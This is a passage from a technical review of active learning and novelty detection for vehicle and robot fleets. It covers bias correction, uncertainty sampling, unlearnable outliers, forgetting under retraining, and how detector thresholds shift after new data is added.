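At step m, N − m + 1 inputs are left. If the system picks among them at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1), so the bracketed term is zero and the weight is 1. If the trigger makes an input ten times as likely to be picked as it would be at random, the bracketed term is −0.9 and the weight is about 0.1, as long as the pool is much larger than the budget. If the system labels the whole pool, M equals N and every weight is 1, because no bias is left to correct.

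The weights can't correct for inputs that had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate is then too low by exactly the total loss on those inputs divided by the pool size. A novelty detector with a fixed threshold causes this problem because any input that scores below the threshold has a selection probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is to make selection partly random, for instance by picking an input uniformly at random in a small share of cases and following the trigger in the rest.

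In the first test of the weights, linear regression was used to fit a straight line to curved data. The selected points over-represented the unusual parts of the curve, so without the weights the line was different from the one fitted to the whole pool. Weighting the points corrected this, and a few points then gave almost the same line as the full pool.

Neural networks, by contrast, did not benefit from the weights. In one experiment, a network of about 80,000 parameters learned to classify handwritten digits from data with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the loss estimate without making it noisier, but networks trained with them did slightly worse on test data than networks trained without them. The weights also made little difference or did slight harm on clothing images, on balanced digits and with a different kind of network.

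They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. Flagged examples are harder than average, so the loss on them overstates the deployment loss. But a flexible network also overfits, meaning it fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss understates the deployment loss. In the digit experiment the two biases were of similar size, so removing only one left nothing to offset the other. A straight line can hardly overfit, so in that experiment the sampling bias dominated and removing it helped.

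The bias may still matter for a fleet, because these experiments used small networks trained on few labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights to help more when a model overfits less and when the data are very unbalanced. A fleet with millions of labelled objects and very rare vehicles may well meet both conditions. They also recommend the weights for measuring a finished model, when overfitting to the training data is no longer a factor. A team could therefore reasonably train without weights and still use them to estimate the error on the road.

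### Why uncertain examples can reduce errors

Biased data can also produce a better classifier than unbiased data. Lewis and Gale (1994) found that, for six of their ten news categories, a classifier trained on 999 selected titles scored higher on average than one trained on the whole pool. Mussmann and Liang (2018) offer an explanation for two-class classifiers in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*.

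People want to minimise the number of wrong answers, which is the zero-one loss in the paper's title. Training can't do this directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no answers, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust them. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. Examples far from the decision boundary (where the model switches from one class to the other) affect this substitute too, and they can shift the boundary to a place where the model makes more mistakes.

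Uncertainty sampling labels only examples in a thin band around the boundary. Within that band the substitute loss is close to a straight line, so every example pushes the model toward its own label with about the same strength. Suppose that 70 of 100 examples in the band are positive and 30 are negative. The net push extends the positive side. This is also the direction that reduces mistakes, because the model would be right on 70 of these examples if the positive side covered the whole band, but on only 30 if the negative side did.

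Mussmann and Liang prove a general version of this:

expected gradient of the training loss = η × gradient of the smoothed classification error.

A gradient gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Training moves the opposite way and η is positive, so the expected step lowers the smoothed error, given enough regularisation (a penalty that keeps each update small). The smoothing replaces the abrupt change from "right" to "wrong" with a ramp as wide as the band. The proof requires a convex loss, one with a single valley, so it covers linear classifiers but not the deep networks in cars.

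Uncertainty sampling can also leave the classifier stuck as it reduces the classification error, because that error can have several local minima even when the training loss has only one. In an artificial example with four clusters of points, the error had four local minima, at roughly 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Uncertainty sampling ended at any of the four, depending on which two labelled points it started with, while random sampling ended near 20%. In the worse outcomes, an entire cluster was on the wrong side of the boundary, too far from it for the sampler to select any of its points.

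On 22 real datasets, each cut to 10,000 examples, Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling 2,860 times from starting sets of 2 to 7,000 examples. Some runs beat training on all the data, but on most datasets and for most starting set sizes, the average final error was higher than with random sampling. Larger starting sets made the results better and more consistent. This effect is mildly encouraging for a fleet, which starts with a large labelled dataset, but the benefit Lewis and Gale saw still isn't reliable.

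### Labels the model cannot use

A correct label can also teach the model nothing. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight ways of choosing examples to label for models that answer questions about pictures. None reliably beat random choice across five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The paper varied the starting set from 5% to 50% of the pool, so a poor start does not explain the failure.

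To find the cause, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded how much probability it gave to the correct answer after each pass through the data. For most examples, this probability ended up high. But for 25–30% of the questions in one dataset, it stayed low throughout training, which means the model never learned these questions despite repeatedly seeing their answers.

The researchers call such examples collective outliers because they come in groups. Some questions require reading, such as "What is the first word on the black car?", and the models could not read text in images. Others require outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a blanket means. In a second dataset, some questions had several right answers ("What is on the shelf?", with several objects on it), and others needed more steps of reasoning than the models could manage. The researchers looked at 100 hard examples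 from each dataset and could place all of them in such groups.

The selection methods first chose questions the model could not learn, and turned to learnable ones only as the unlearnable ones ran low. Uncertainty scores picked the unlearnable questions because the model was unsure about them. A method that measures disagreement within the model, meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, picked them too. Methods that look for variety in feature space chose them because they looked different from the labelled data. The model never learned useful features for these questions, so they still looked different after labelling, and the methods kept choosing more of them.

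This complicates the idea of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data could remove. The word on the black car isn't ambiguous, and a model that could read would get it right, but more data of this kind did not help the model in the experiment. Whether a label can reduce uncertainty depends on what the model can learn as well as on the input, as Xiaomi's variant without causal reasoning also showed.

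When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool that the model learned worst, selection needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice to do equally well. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped less still. This is strong evidence that the outliers had made selection less effective. A working loop couldn't copy this method, because identifying the outliers required labels for the whole pool, but it could watch for kinds of input that the model isn't learning. If labellers have supplied hundreds of examples of one kind and the model's accuracy on further examples of it hasn't improved, the team probably needs a different model or sensor, and the rest of the budget should go elsewhere.

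### Which uncertainty should the trigger use?

The standard advice is to label inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, since labelling an ambiguous input wastes a label. Researchers tested this advice in 2025 and 2026 and got conflicting results.

The best result for epistemic uncertainty comes from Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. They avoided the problem of estimating uncertainty by building a world in which they could calculate it. They trained normalizing flows on photographs, one for each class, and used the flows to generate new images. A flow gives the exact probability of an image under its class, so Bayes' rule gives the true probability p of each class for any generated image. The expected loss of a classifier that predicts probabilities q then splits exactly:

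loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p), the entropy of the true probabilities, is the aleatoric part. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part and measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. On small images based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, choosing images to label by the exact epistemic part raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing the same number by the entropy of the classifier's predictions. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same middling level of performance. On an easier set with only cats, dogs and wild animals, every method ended at about 97–98%.

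A real trigger cannot use this score, because calculating it requires the right answer. Suppose a classifier gives 99% to the wrong class and 1% to the right one, on an unambiguous image. The entropy of its prediction is 0.06 nats, close to the minimum, so an entropy trigger would not select the image. The exact epistemic score is about 4.6 nats, which ranks the image near the top. Some of the 1.6-fold advantage may therefore come from finding confident errors, which a working detector tends to miss. Khorasani and colleagues describe their method as an upper bound on what selection by uncertainty can achieve, which seems right.

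Epistemic uncertainty loses its advantage over total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, when both have to be estimated. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many estimators on two tabular datasets and the CIFAR-10 photographs, using benchmarks released with *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods. Each run started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 more in each of nine or ten rounds. Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty throughout, and clearly better on one of the tabular datasets. The best strategy overall was margin sampling, which labels the inputs where the model's two most probable classes are closest in probability. With two classes, this is the rule Lewis and Gale used.

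On the tabular data, no uncertainty method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most didn't even beat the same network with random sampling. On CIFAR-10, ensembles came out ahead, but mostly because an ensemble is a better classifier. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, the ensemble matched the single network with margin sampling. A team that switches to an ensemble and sees its accuracy rise could easily credit the trigger by mistake.

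Hofman and colleagues suggest that including aleatoric uncertainty helps because it is high near decision boundaries, where labels are useful. This fits Mussmann and Liang's argument that examples near the boundary indicate which way to move it, even if each label is partly random. It may also explain why avoiding ambiguous inputs works in some settings and fails in others. The model can learn nothing from a vehicle almost wholly hidden behind a lorry, but an object halfway between two classes can help to place the boundary between them.

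Part of the gap between exact and estimated uncertainty is probably due to bad estimates, which are most likely on unfamiliar inputs. *When Active Learning Fails* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that predict the properties of materials. They trained a model on compounds without fluorine, then had it select fluorine compounds to learn from, and did the same with iron. The model performed well on iron. Its average error in predicting formation energy, the energy involved in forming a compound from its elements, rose from 0.037 to 0.064 electronvolts per atom. With fluorine, the error rose from 0.036 to 1.091, a thirtyfold increase.

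They also calibrated the uncertainties on familiar compounds so that, for example, 90% of true values fell within the model's 90% intervals. This calibration did not carry over reliably to the unfamiliar compounds and sometimes made their uncertainties worse. For fluorine, choosing the most uncertain compounds did no better than choosing at random until the model had trained on about a fifth of those available. For iron, some versions of the uncertainty score did slightly better than random choice, but the error bars overlapped. The score was least useful where the model was most wrong, which is discouraging for a method meant to find a model's weaknesses. Part of the calibration multiplied every uncertainty by the same factor, which could not have improved the selection because the order stays the same and the trigger picks the same inputs.

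Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty may still not identify the most useful inputs to label. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the spread of their answers as the true probabilities. This let them calculate the model's regret on each image, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible prediction. For the usual log loss, regret equals the exact epistemic score of Khorasani and colleagues. Choosing images to label by regret generally worked less well than choosing them by the plain entropy of the model's predictions. On a group of datasets that includes plankton and microscope images, regret did about as well as random choice or worse. On photographs of faces, where the task was to guess the person's age, it beat random choice, but entropy generally did better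 still.

Their reason is that regret describes one input, while the value of a label depends on how it changes the model everywhere. For example, a strange vehicle might have a regret of 0.8 but resemble nothing else on the road. If it accounts for one object in a million, learning it perfectly lowers the average regret by only 0.0000008. A second vehicle could have a regret of only 0.1 but resemble 1% of traffic. If its label halved the regret on all of that traffic, the average would fall by 0.0005, about 600 times as much. The ideal score would be this expected reduction in error, but calculating it means retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label.

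That leaves a conflict between two experiments that both used exact scores. Differences in the data may explain it. The generated images were mostly unambiguous and came from the same few sources, so an error on one image probably had much in common with errors on others. Errors on plankton may have less in common with each other. In Waymo's oracle experiment, choosing by true error did not help, which is closer to the plankton result.

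How epistemic uncertainty is calculated also matters. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that a trigger should respond only when plausible models disagree about the most probable class. If two models give the class "truck" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for one object, both answer "truck" and the disagreement score is zero. If they give 0.6 and 0.45 for another object, their answers differ and the score is 0.05. The usual entropy-based measure ranks the objects in the opposite order, with 0.09 bits for the first and 0.02 for the second. In tests on handwritten digits and medical images, the disagreement score needed the fewest labels. The main comparison was only with other epistemic scores, so it doesn't show that this score beats margin sampling.

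For now, margin sampling is a sensible default for improving average accuracy, and it takes almost no compute. But the strange vehicle with a regret of 0.8 hardly affects that average, and it may be the one that the car hits. Density in feature space was better at finding such vehicles in Waymo's experiment, and no result in the newer benchmarks contradicts this.

### Why a model can forget what it knew

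Training on rare cases can also make a model worse at common ones. The risk is greatest when engineers continue training the existing model on only the newly flagged examples, which takes much less compute than training a new model on all the data.

Suppose the new examples all show pickups being towed backwards. A model could fit them by learning to detect the tow truck, or by learning that vehicles travel in the direction opposite to the one they face. The second rule is wrong for ordinary traffic, but no example in the new batch contradicts it. If the model learned it, the training loss would fall to nearly zero while forecasts for ordinary traffic got worse.

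For one small training step, the change in the loss on ordinary inputs is approximately

−η × (gradient of ordinary loss · gradient of flagged loss),

where η is the size of the step and the dot is the product of the two directions. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, the product is positive and learning the flagged examples also helps with ordinary ones. If they point in opposing directions, each step that improves the model on towed pickups makes it worse on ordinary traffic. The parameters are shared, so the model can get worse on inputs that have little in common with those it is learning.

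The usual remedy is replay: mixing old examples into the new training batches. If a share r of the examples are old, training minimises

r × (loss on old examples) + (1 − r) × (loss on flagged examples).

The absurd rule now does badly on every ordinary car in the batch, so training pushes the model to detect the tow truck instead. Xiaomi's engineers build this kind of batch by combining corrected examples with a sample of old data.

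Replay is closely related to importance weighting. If ordinary objects make up 99% of traffic, a batch with 99% ordinary examples has the same average loss as an evenly mixed batch that weights ordinary examples by 1.98 and the rest by 0.02. But at that setting the model trains on few towed pickups and may learn them slowly. A lower r speeds this up but gives less protection to what the model had already learned. A flexible model may fit both groups well whatever the mix, while a model too simple for that has to fit one group worse to fit the other better.

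Replaying a random sample of old data protects common inputs far better than rare ones. Suppose engineers replay 10,000 old examples, and an unusual vehicle that the model learned in an earlier round makes up one in 100,000 of the stored data. The chance that the sample contains no such vehicle is about 90%. The model can then forget the vehicle while learning the next one, and whether anyone notices depends partly on how the novelty detector scores it by then. Deliberately replaying examples from every earlier round reduces this risk.

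Training a new model from scratch on all the data, as Haussmann and colleagues did at NVIDIA, avoids the problem of learning in sequence. But the data still doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs on the road. The new model may also get some inputs wrong that the old one got right, and permanent tests like those in Tesla's loop can catch some of these errors.

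## What happens to the novelty detector once flagged inputs count as familiar?

A novelty detector decides whether to flag an input using reference data, learned features for comparing the input with those data, and a threshold. One round of data collection can change all three. The newly labelled inputs join the reference data, retraining the model changes the features if the detector takes them from the model, and engineers often then recompute the threshold. Any of these changes can remove a flag even if the model has learned nothing, with a likelihood that depends on the kind of detector.

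### What the common detectors measure

A Gaussian detector summarises the reference data by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary and which of them vary together. It scores an input with features z by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the input and the mean. Every reference point contributes to the mean μ and covariance Σ, so adding reference data can change the scores of inputs that look nothing like the new data.

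A nearest-neighbour detector stores the reference points themselves. Its score is the distance from an input to the closest point, or the average distance to the closest few. A new reference point lowers the score only for inputs that are closer to it than to their previous neighbours.

Ensembles have no separate reference data, because the training data affect the novelty score only through the networks. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains several copies of a robot's policy, the network that chooses its actions, each on a different random sample of human demonstrations. It measures a situation's novelty by the variance of the actions the copies propose. Once a person has shown the robot what to do in that situation, all the copies train on the demonstration and their proposals converge. Retraining an ensemble therefore also refits its novelty detector. The copies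 usually converge because they have learned the right action, but networks can also converge on a poor answer, as Young's eight networks did.

The detector that requires the least computation uses softmax confidence. The softmax function turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and the detector flags an input if the highest probability is low. Training on a labelled input raises the probability of its label, so the detector stops flagging that input as the model becomes confident. If the model has learned a rule that happens to fit the new examples, it may become just as confident about similar inputs for which the rule is wrong.

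### What a hundred new points do

Suppose a detector uses one feature. Its reference data are 900 points with mean 0 and variance 1, and it flags anything more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. The fleet then meets a new kind of object with values around 6. The detector flags 100 of these objects, people label them, and engineers add them to the reference data. The new points have mean 6 and variance 1, so for the combined data

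mean = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6,

variance = 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6² = 4.24.

The second term of the variance comes from the gap between the two groups. The standard deviation is now about 2.06, and the scores change as follows.

| Input | Score before | Score after | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 2.6 | No |
| 7 | 7.0 | 3.1 | Yes |
| −5 | 5.0 | 2.7 | No |

The detector has stopped flagging inputs at 6, as intended. It has also stopped flagging inputs at −5, although nobody collected data there. If the model often errs at −5, the detector now misses a weakness it used to flag, even though every label was correct. It still flags about a fifth of the new group, including ordinary members such as 7.

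If the new points arrive gradually, with the same mean and variance throughout, the detector stops flagging −5, in the region nobody looked at, with the 65th point. It keeps flagging 6, in the region people labelled, until the 71st. With many features, the effect is narrower. If the old and new data have the same internal spread, the variance grows only along the line that joins them, so the detector is most likely to miss inputs on the opposite side of the old data from the new.

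Giving the new group its own mean avoids the problem. If the detector measures the distance to the nearer of the two means, in units of the spread within each group, the score at 6 falls to 0 and the score at −5 stays at 5. Many detectors already use one mean per class, but that helps only if the new objects get their own class. A pickup towed backwards is still a "vehicle", so its features would go into the existing vehicle mean unless engineers looked for separate clusters within the class.

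A nearest-neighbour score also avoids it. The lowest of the 900 original points is probably near −3.2, so −5 is about 1.8 away from its nearest neighbour, however many points engineers add around 6. But such a detector accepts a new kind of input too quickly. Adding a single reference point at 6 reduces the distance there to zero, while the Gaussian score at 6 would fall only from 6.0 to 5.9, and a model rarely learns much from one example. Averaging over several neighbours delays the change, but the number of neighbours is still unrelated to how many examples the model needs.

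### New features, old summaries

Retraining moves inputs around in feature space, so an input's novelty score can change even if the reference data stay the same. Aljundi and colleagues point to this problem in a Gaussian detector that computed the means and covariance of earlier tasks when the model learned those tasks, and didn't update them afterward. After later training, the stored means may no longer match the old inputs' positions. Engineers who have kept the old inputs can fix this by passing them through the retrained network and recomputing the means and covariance.

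A fixed threshold has a similar weakness. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) built a robot system that requests human help when its predicted future states are far from every human demonstration. After each round, they retrained the network that computes the features used to measure this distance, but kept the threshold at 0.06. Distances between learned features have no fixed unit. If retraining halved them all, an input at 0.10 would fall to 0.05 and no longer be flagged, even with no new reference data.

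Their results show no sign of such a failure. Between the second and third rounds, success rose from 93.2% to 98.7% on a simulated threading task and from 80.0% to 82.9% on a physical gear assembly. But these figures include human help, and a separate classifier also raised alarms, so they are weak evidence about the distance threshold alone.

### Thresholds that move

Engineers can choose what share of inputs to flag instead of setting a fixed distance threshold. In ThriftyDAgger, the user states how often the robot may ask for help, say in 1% of time steps. The system then sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the novelty scores from situations the robot has visited. This is convenient when people have limited time, and it still works after retraining changes the scale of the scores.

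A percentile threshold also keeps the flag rate roughly constant, whatever the model has learned. Suppose a fleet encounters a million objects a day and always flags the 10,000 with the highest scores. If the model errs on 50,000 objects, at least 40,000 errors go unflagged. If it improves until it errs on only 500, at least 9,500 of the flags are false alarms. The flag rate can still drift a little, since ThriftyDAgger calculates the percentile from past situations and new ones may differ.

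Hoque and colleagues' robot asks for help when a situation is novel and also when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. They include the second condition because a familiar situation can still require precision, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth. The estimate is based on whether earlier attempts reached their goal, so it can stay low for a situation the robot has seen many times but still handles badly.

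A more common rule fixes the share of *reference* data that the detector accepts, usually at 95%. The Gaussian example still goes wrong under this rule. Before the update, the detector accepts inputs between about −2 and 2. After the 100 new points join the reference data, it accepts inputs between −4.8 and 6.0. It no longer flags an input at −4, but it still flags half of the new group.

Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, tested how much a better threshold can help. Their system learned five of the ten handwritten digits and then received the others one at a time. When it detected a new digit, it requested labelled examples and learned the digit. The original detector flags an image if its similarity to the best-matching class is more than one standard deviation below that class's average. For comparison, they also searched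 for the best threshold by looking at the new digit in advance. They scored each threshold by averaging its accuracy on known digits and its detection rate for the new one.

| Digits already known | New digit flagged, original threshold | New digit flagged, hindsight threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 83% |
| 6 | 51% | 60% |
| 7 | 26% | 44% |
| 8 | 26% | 30% |
| 9 | 23% | 32% |

The system recalculated the thresholds after learning each new digit, because learning had shifted the network's responses to the old ones, but detection still collapsed. Even the hindsight threshold recovered little, which suggests that the scores of new and known digits had come to overlap. Crowding probably explains part of the decline, since with nine known digits, the tenth is likely to resemble one of them. Results also varied widely between the ten runs, with standard deviations of roughly 18 to 29 percentage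 points once the system knew six or more digits. Accuracy on known digits under the original threshold also fell, from 85% to 58%, so mastery of the old digits doesn't explain why the detector missed new ones.

### A score that falls with exposure alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built a novelty score that has no connection with the task. They wanted a game-playing program to seek out unfamiliar situations in games that rarely award points. Their method uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the program has seen. The novelty of a screen x is the predictor's squared error:

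score(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

In a test of the idea on handwritten digits, the predictor trained on a fixed number of images, mostly zeros, plus a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of that other digit it trained on, the lower its error on fresh images of the same digit. The predictor received no labels and did not learn to tell digits apart.

A fleet operator could train the predictor on 10,000 recordings of towed pickups before anyone had labelled them. The novelty score for towed pickups would fall, even though the forecasting model had not trained on any of the recordings. The score would fall just as far if the labels later turned out to be wrong.

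Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can have a high error: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or flexibility, and training that fails to find a good solution. For random network distillation, they chose a fixed, randomly initialized network as the target because its outputs are deterministic and the predictor can represent them. This helps with exploration, because the program doesn't keep returning to unpredictable inputs such as television static. In a collection loop, however, it removes signals that an engineer would want. The models that Karamcheti and colleagues studied could not read text in pictures, however many labelled examples they were trained on. Random network distillation would have scored those pictures as familiar after enough exposure, because predicting the random network's outputs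 doesn't require reading the text.

In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the novelty score jumped when the program lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The jumps were smaller for events the program had already encountered several times, and the largest came when it first picked up a torch. If the program kept dying in the same way, each death would presumably score lower than the last. Using this score to explore, the program consistently found more than half of the rooms, even without access to the game's points.

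Burda and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, this score (the predictor's error) estimates the variance, or disagreement, of an ensemble trained to output zero for every input. Members of such an ensemble agree on familiar inputs even though the answer they learned is meaningless. A later variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution to make the score more consistent and its decline easier to analyse, but the score still measures the error in predicting an arbitrary target.

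### A robot fleet that loosens its own detector

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system designed to flag less as its robots improve. Robot arms carry out household tasks such as setting a mug in a coffee machine. When the system predicts trouble, it calls a person, who can take control, and the robots later train on the recordings.

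The predictions come from a visual world model, a network that learns from recorded movements to predict how a scene will develop. The researchers train it once and then freeze it. While a robot works, the model generates several possible futures, and two predictors evaluate them. A failure classifier detects states like those just before earlier human interventions. A novelty detector measures how far the predicted states lie from the nearest cluster centre for that task.

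After each round, the system recomputes the cluster centres from the data of all rounds so far, so situations that the robots have been through become familiar. The features do not change, because the world model is frozen. The threshold does. It is the distance at the θ-th percentile of a set of held-out states, where

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2a)

and a is the share of time steps in which the robot acts alone. The formula printed in the paper has the share of human intervention in place of a, but then the detector would loosen as people intervened *more*. The plotted curve uses the autonomous share, which matches the behaviour that the paper describes. A robot that never acts alone gets a θ of 77.5, so the detector flags the most distant 22.5% of held-out states. At half autonomy it flags 8.4%, and at full autonomy 5.5%.

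The experiment ran for three rounds, with 12 groups of tasks in simulation and 10 tasks on a physical robot. People watched all the time in the first round, then only when a predictor raised an alarm in the next two. The robots made 100 attempts at each simulated task per round and 60 at each physical one.

After each round, Liu and colleagues also tested the robots with the monitoring switched off. Success without help rose by 13% in simulation and by 45% on the physical robot. With monitoring and human help, the success rate exceeded 95% in both settings. To measure workload, they divided the success rate by one plus the amount of human intervention per time step. A 96% success rate scores 0.80 if people control a fifth of the steps and 0.91 if they control a twentieth. Over the rounds, this score rose, the predictors raised fewer alarms, and people intervened less.

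This is decent evidence that a detector can flag less because the system has become more capable. It is convincing because the detector had no part in the test without monitoring. But average success doesn't show whether the robots had learned to handle the specific situations that were no longer flagged. In a separate test, a person supervised every movement, and the researchers checked how well the alarms matched that person's interventions. For setting up a coffee mug, novelty detection alone scored 85.1%, and both predictors together scored 99.4%. For turning off a tap, the figures were 11.3% and 45.0%.

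Errors that raise no alarm also help loosen the threshold. From the second round on, people intervene only if an alarm has made them watch, so these errors count as successful autonomy. Having people watch a small random share of attempts in every round would give a less biased intervention rate, but it would take some extra work.

On five simulated tasks, Sirius-Fleet succeeded more often and used human effort more efficiently than three earlier systems, including ThriftyDAgger. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to its adaptive threshold, because a fixed one was too strict for some tasks and too lax for others. That seems plausible, although the systems also differed in other ways.

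### What detectors make of forgotten inputs

Most loops retrain the features instead of freezing them. Aljundi and colleagues measured how this affects several detectors by training image classifiers in stages, adding new classes at each stage. One sequence split 200 ImageNet classes into ten stages. Another used eight datasets in turn, including images of flowers, birds, aircraft and house numbers. The researchers added classes on a fixed schedule regardless of what the detectors flagged, so the experiment tests the effect of retraining, not of uncertainty-triggered data collection.

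After each stage, they sorted the test images into three sets. The In set held images of learned classes that the model classified correctly. The Out set held images of classes it had not yet learned. The Forgotten set held images of earlier classes that the model no longer classified correctly.

The study compared softmax confidence with three other detectors. ODIN also uses the model's confidence, but first slightly alters the image and rescales the outputs. The Gaussian detector uses a separate mean for each class. The third is a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns what the training data look like.

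Detection generally got worse as the stages went on, even though the In set contained only images that the model still classified correctly. On the ImageNet classes, with no protection against forgetting, softmax confidence ended with an AUROC of 0.64 for classes from earlier stages and 0.80 for the most recent ones. Two standard protections raised the AUROC for earlier classes to 0.75 and 0.77, but lowered it for recent classes to 0.74 and 0.77, because protecting old knowledge made the new classes harder to learn. The Gaussian detector and the autoencoder did considerably worse than softmax confidence, and the autoencoder was itself prone to forgetting.

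The next table gives the lowest possible error in separating forgotten images from those the model still got right. Random guessing would give an error of 50%.

| Training | Detector | After second stage | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets, no protection | Softmax | 19.2% | 36.6% |
| Eight datasets, no protection | Gaussian | 49.9% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet classes, no protection | Softmax | 31.3% | 36.4% |
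| ImageNet classes, no protection | Gaussian | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet classes, replay of 25 images per class | Softmax | 21.3% | 30.8% |
| ImageNet classes, replay of 25 images per class | Gaussian | 37.5% | 38.5% |

At first, softmax confidence separated many forgotten images from those the model still got right, but it did so less well after more training. The Gaussian detector scored most forgotten images much like the remembered ones. Aljundi and colleagues suggest that forgetting shows up first in the output layer, which softmax confidence uses directly and a feature-based detector does not. On the ImageNet classes, softmax confidence could barely distinguish forgotten images from classes the model had never seen. This helps a little, because a detector that flags new classes would also flag some forgotten inputs.

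These models forgot far more than a well-run fleet's models should. The one trained with 25 stored images per class ended with 26% accuracy. A company that retrains on all its data would probably see a smaller effect. Still, the experiment gives a reason to prefer softmax confidence over distances in feature space for detecting that a model has lost an ability, even though density in feature space worked better for finding rare vehicles at Waymo.

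There is also a theoretical reason to expect learning and detection to go together, at least in part. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, consider a classifier that learns one group of classes after another. The probability that it gives to a class splits into two factors:

P(class | input) = P(group | input) × P(class | input, group).

A classifier can do well only if both factors are accurate, and they prove that choosing the right group is closely tied to detecting, for each group, the inputs that belong to the others. A model that stays accurate across all its classes must therefore still tell the groups apart. But this result concerns groups the model has already learned, so high accuracy on them doesn't guarantee that the model will detect a kind of input nobody has collected.

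### When feedback improves the detector

Updating a detector can also improve it, particularly if people label the unfamiliar inputs and the detector keeps treating them as unfamiliar. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) left the object-detection model unchanged and trained a small separate network on its features to distinguish known objects from unknown ones. They imagined a fleet of cars that sends its known-or-unknown decisions to people, who accept or reject each one. Each of five training sessions introduced unknown objects from new classes, and the network also trained on stored features from every earlier session.

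The network also improved at rejecting unknown classes that had not appeared in any session, which is what a fleet needs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known objects, the share of unknown objects that it wrongly accepted fell from 40.4% to 25.0% over the five sessions. In a larger test with 60 known classes, it fell from 65.6% to 41.5%. These gains depended on the training method, since an ordinary classifier trained on the same feedback barely improved in the smaller test. The better network also learned to place known objects close together in feature space, which left more room around them for new ones.

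In this design, a rejected object becomes an example of what the detector should flag. In a collection loop that teaches the model new objects, the same object would join the reference data as familiar. Caldarella and colleagues show that a detector can learn from labels, but they don't test adding flagged objects to the reference data, which is the step that causes trouble in the Gaussian example. The object-detection model also learned nothing, so it kept the weaknesses that were flagged.

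Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, improved a detector without any labels for the deployment data. Suppose a share π of those data is unfamiliar. The share that the detector accepts as familiar is then

(1 − π) × (share of familiar inputs accepted) + π × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted).

They trained the detector to minimize this total while limiting how many known familiar inputs it could flag. A second limit kept the classifier accurate. Because the detector must still accept nearly all familiar inputs, it can lower the total much further only by rejecting unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted by 48 percentage points on average, compared with a strong detector trained only on familiar data.

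The method depends on a trustworthy set of familiar examples. If engineers add flagged inputs to that set after each round, flagging those inputs again counts as a false alarm. Because training limits false alarms, it then pushes the detector to accept these inputs whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, updated a detector for medical images over several rounds. It started with healthy scans only. In the chest X-ray test, 50 new images arrived in each of ten rounds, a fifth of them showing disease. No person labelled them. The detector assigned its own pseudo-labels, which risks reinforcing its mistakes. It then scored each image by

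(distance to familiar examples) − λ × (distance to unfamiliar examples),

and gave a growing role to an ordinary classifier as it gathered more unfamiliar examples. Averaged over the rounds, its AUROC was 0.909, against 0.853 for a Gaussian detector that never changed. But updating did not always help. Across three kinds of scan, four of the seven updating methods did worse on average than the unchanged detector.

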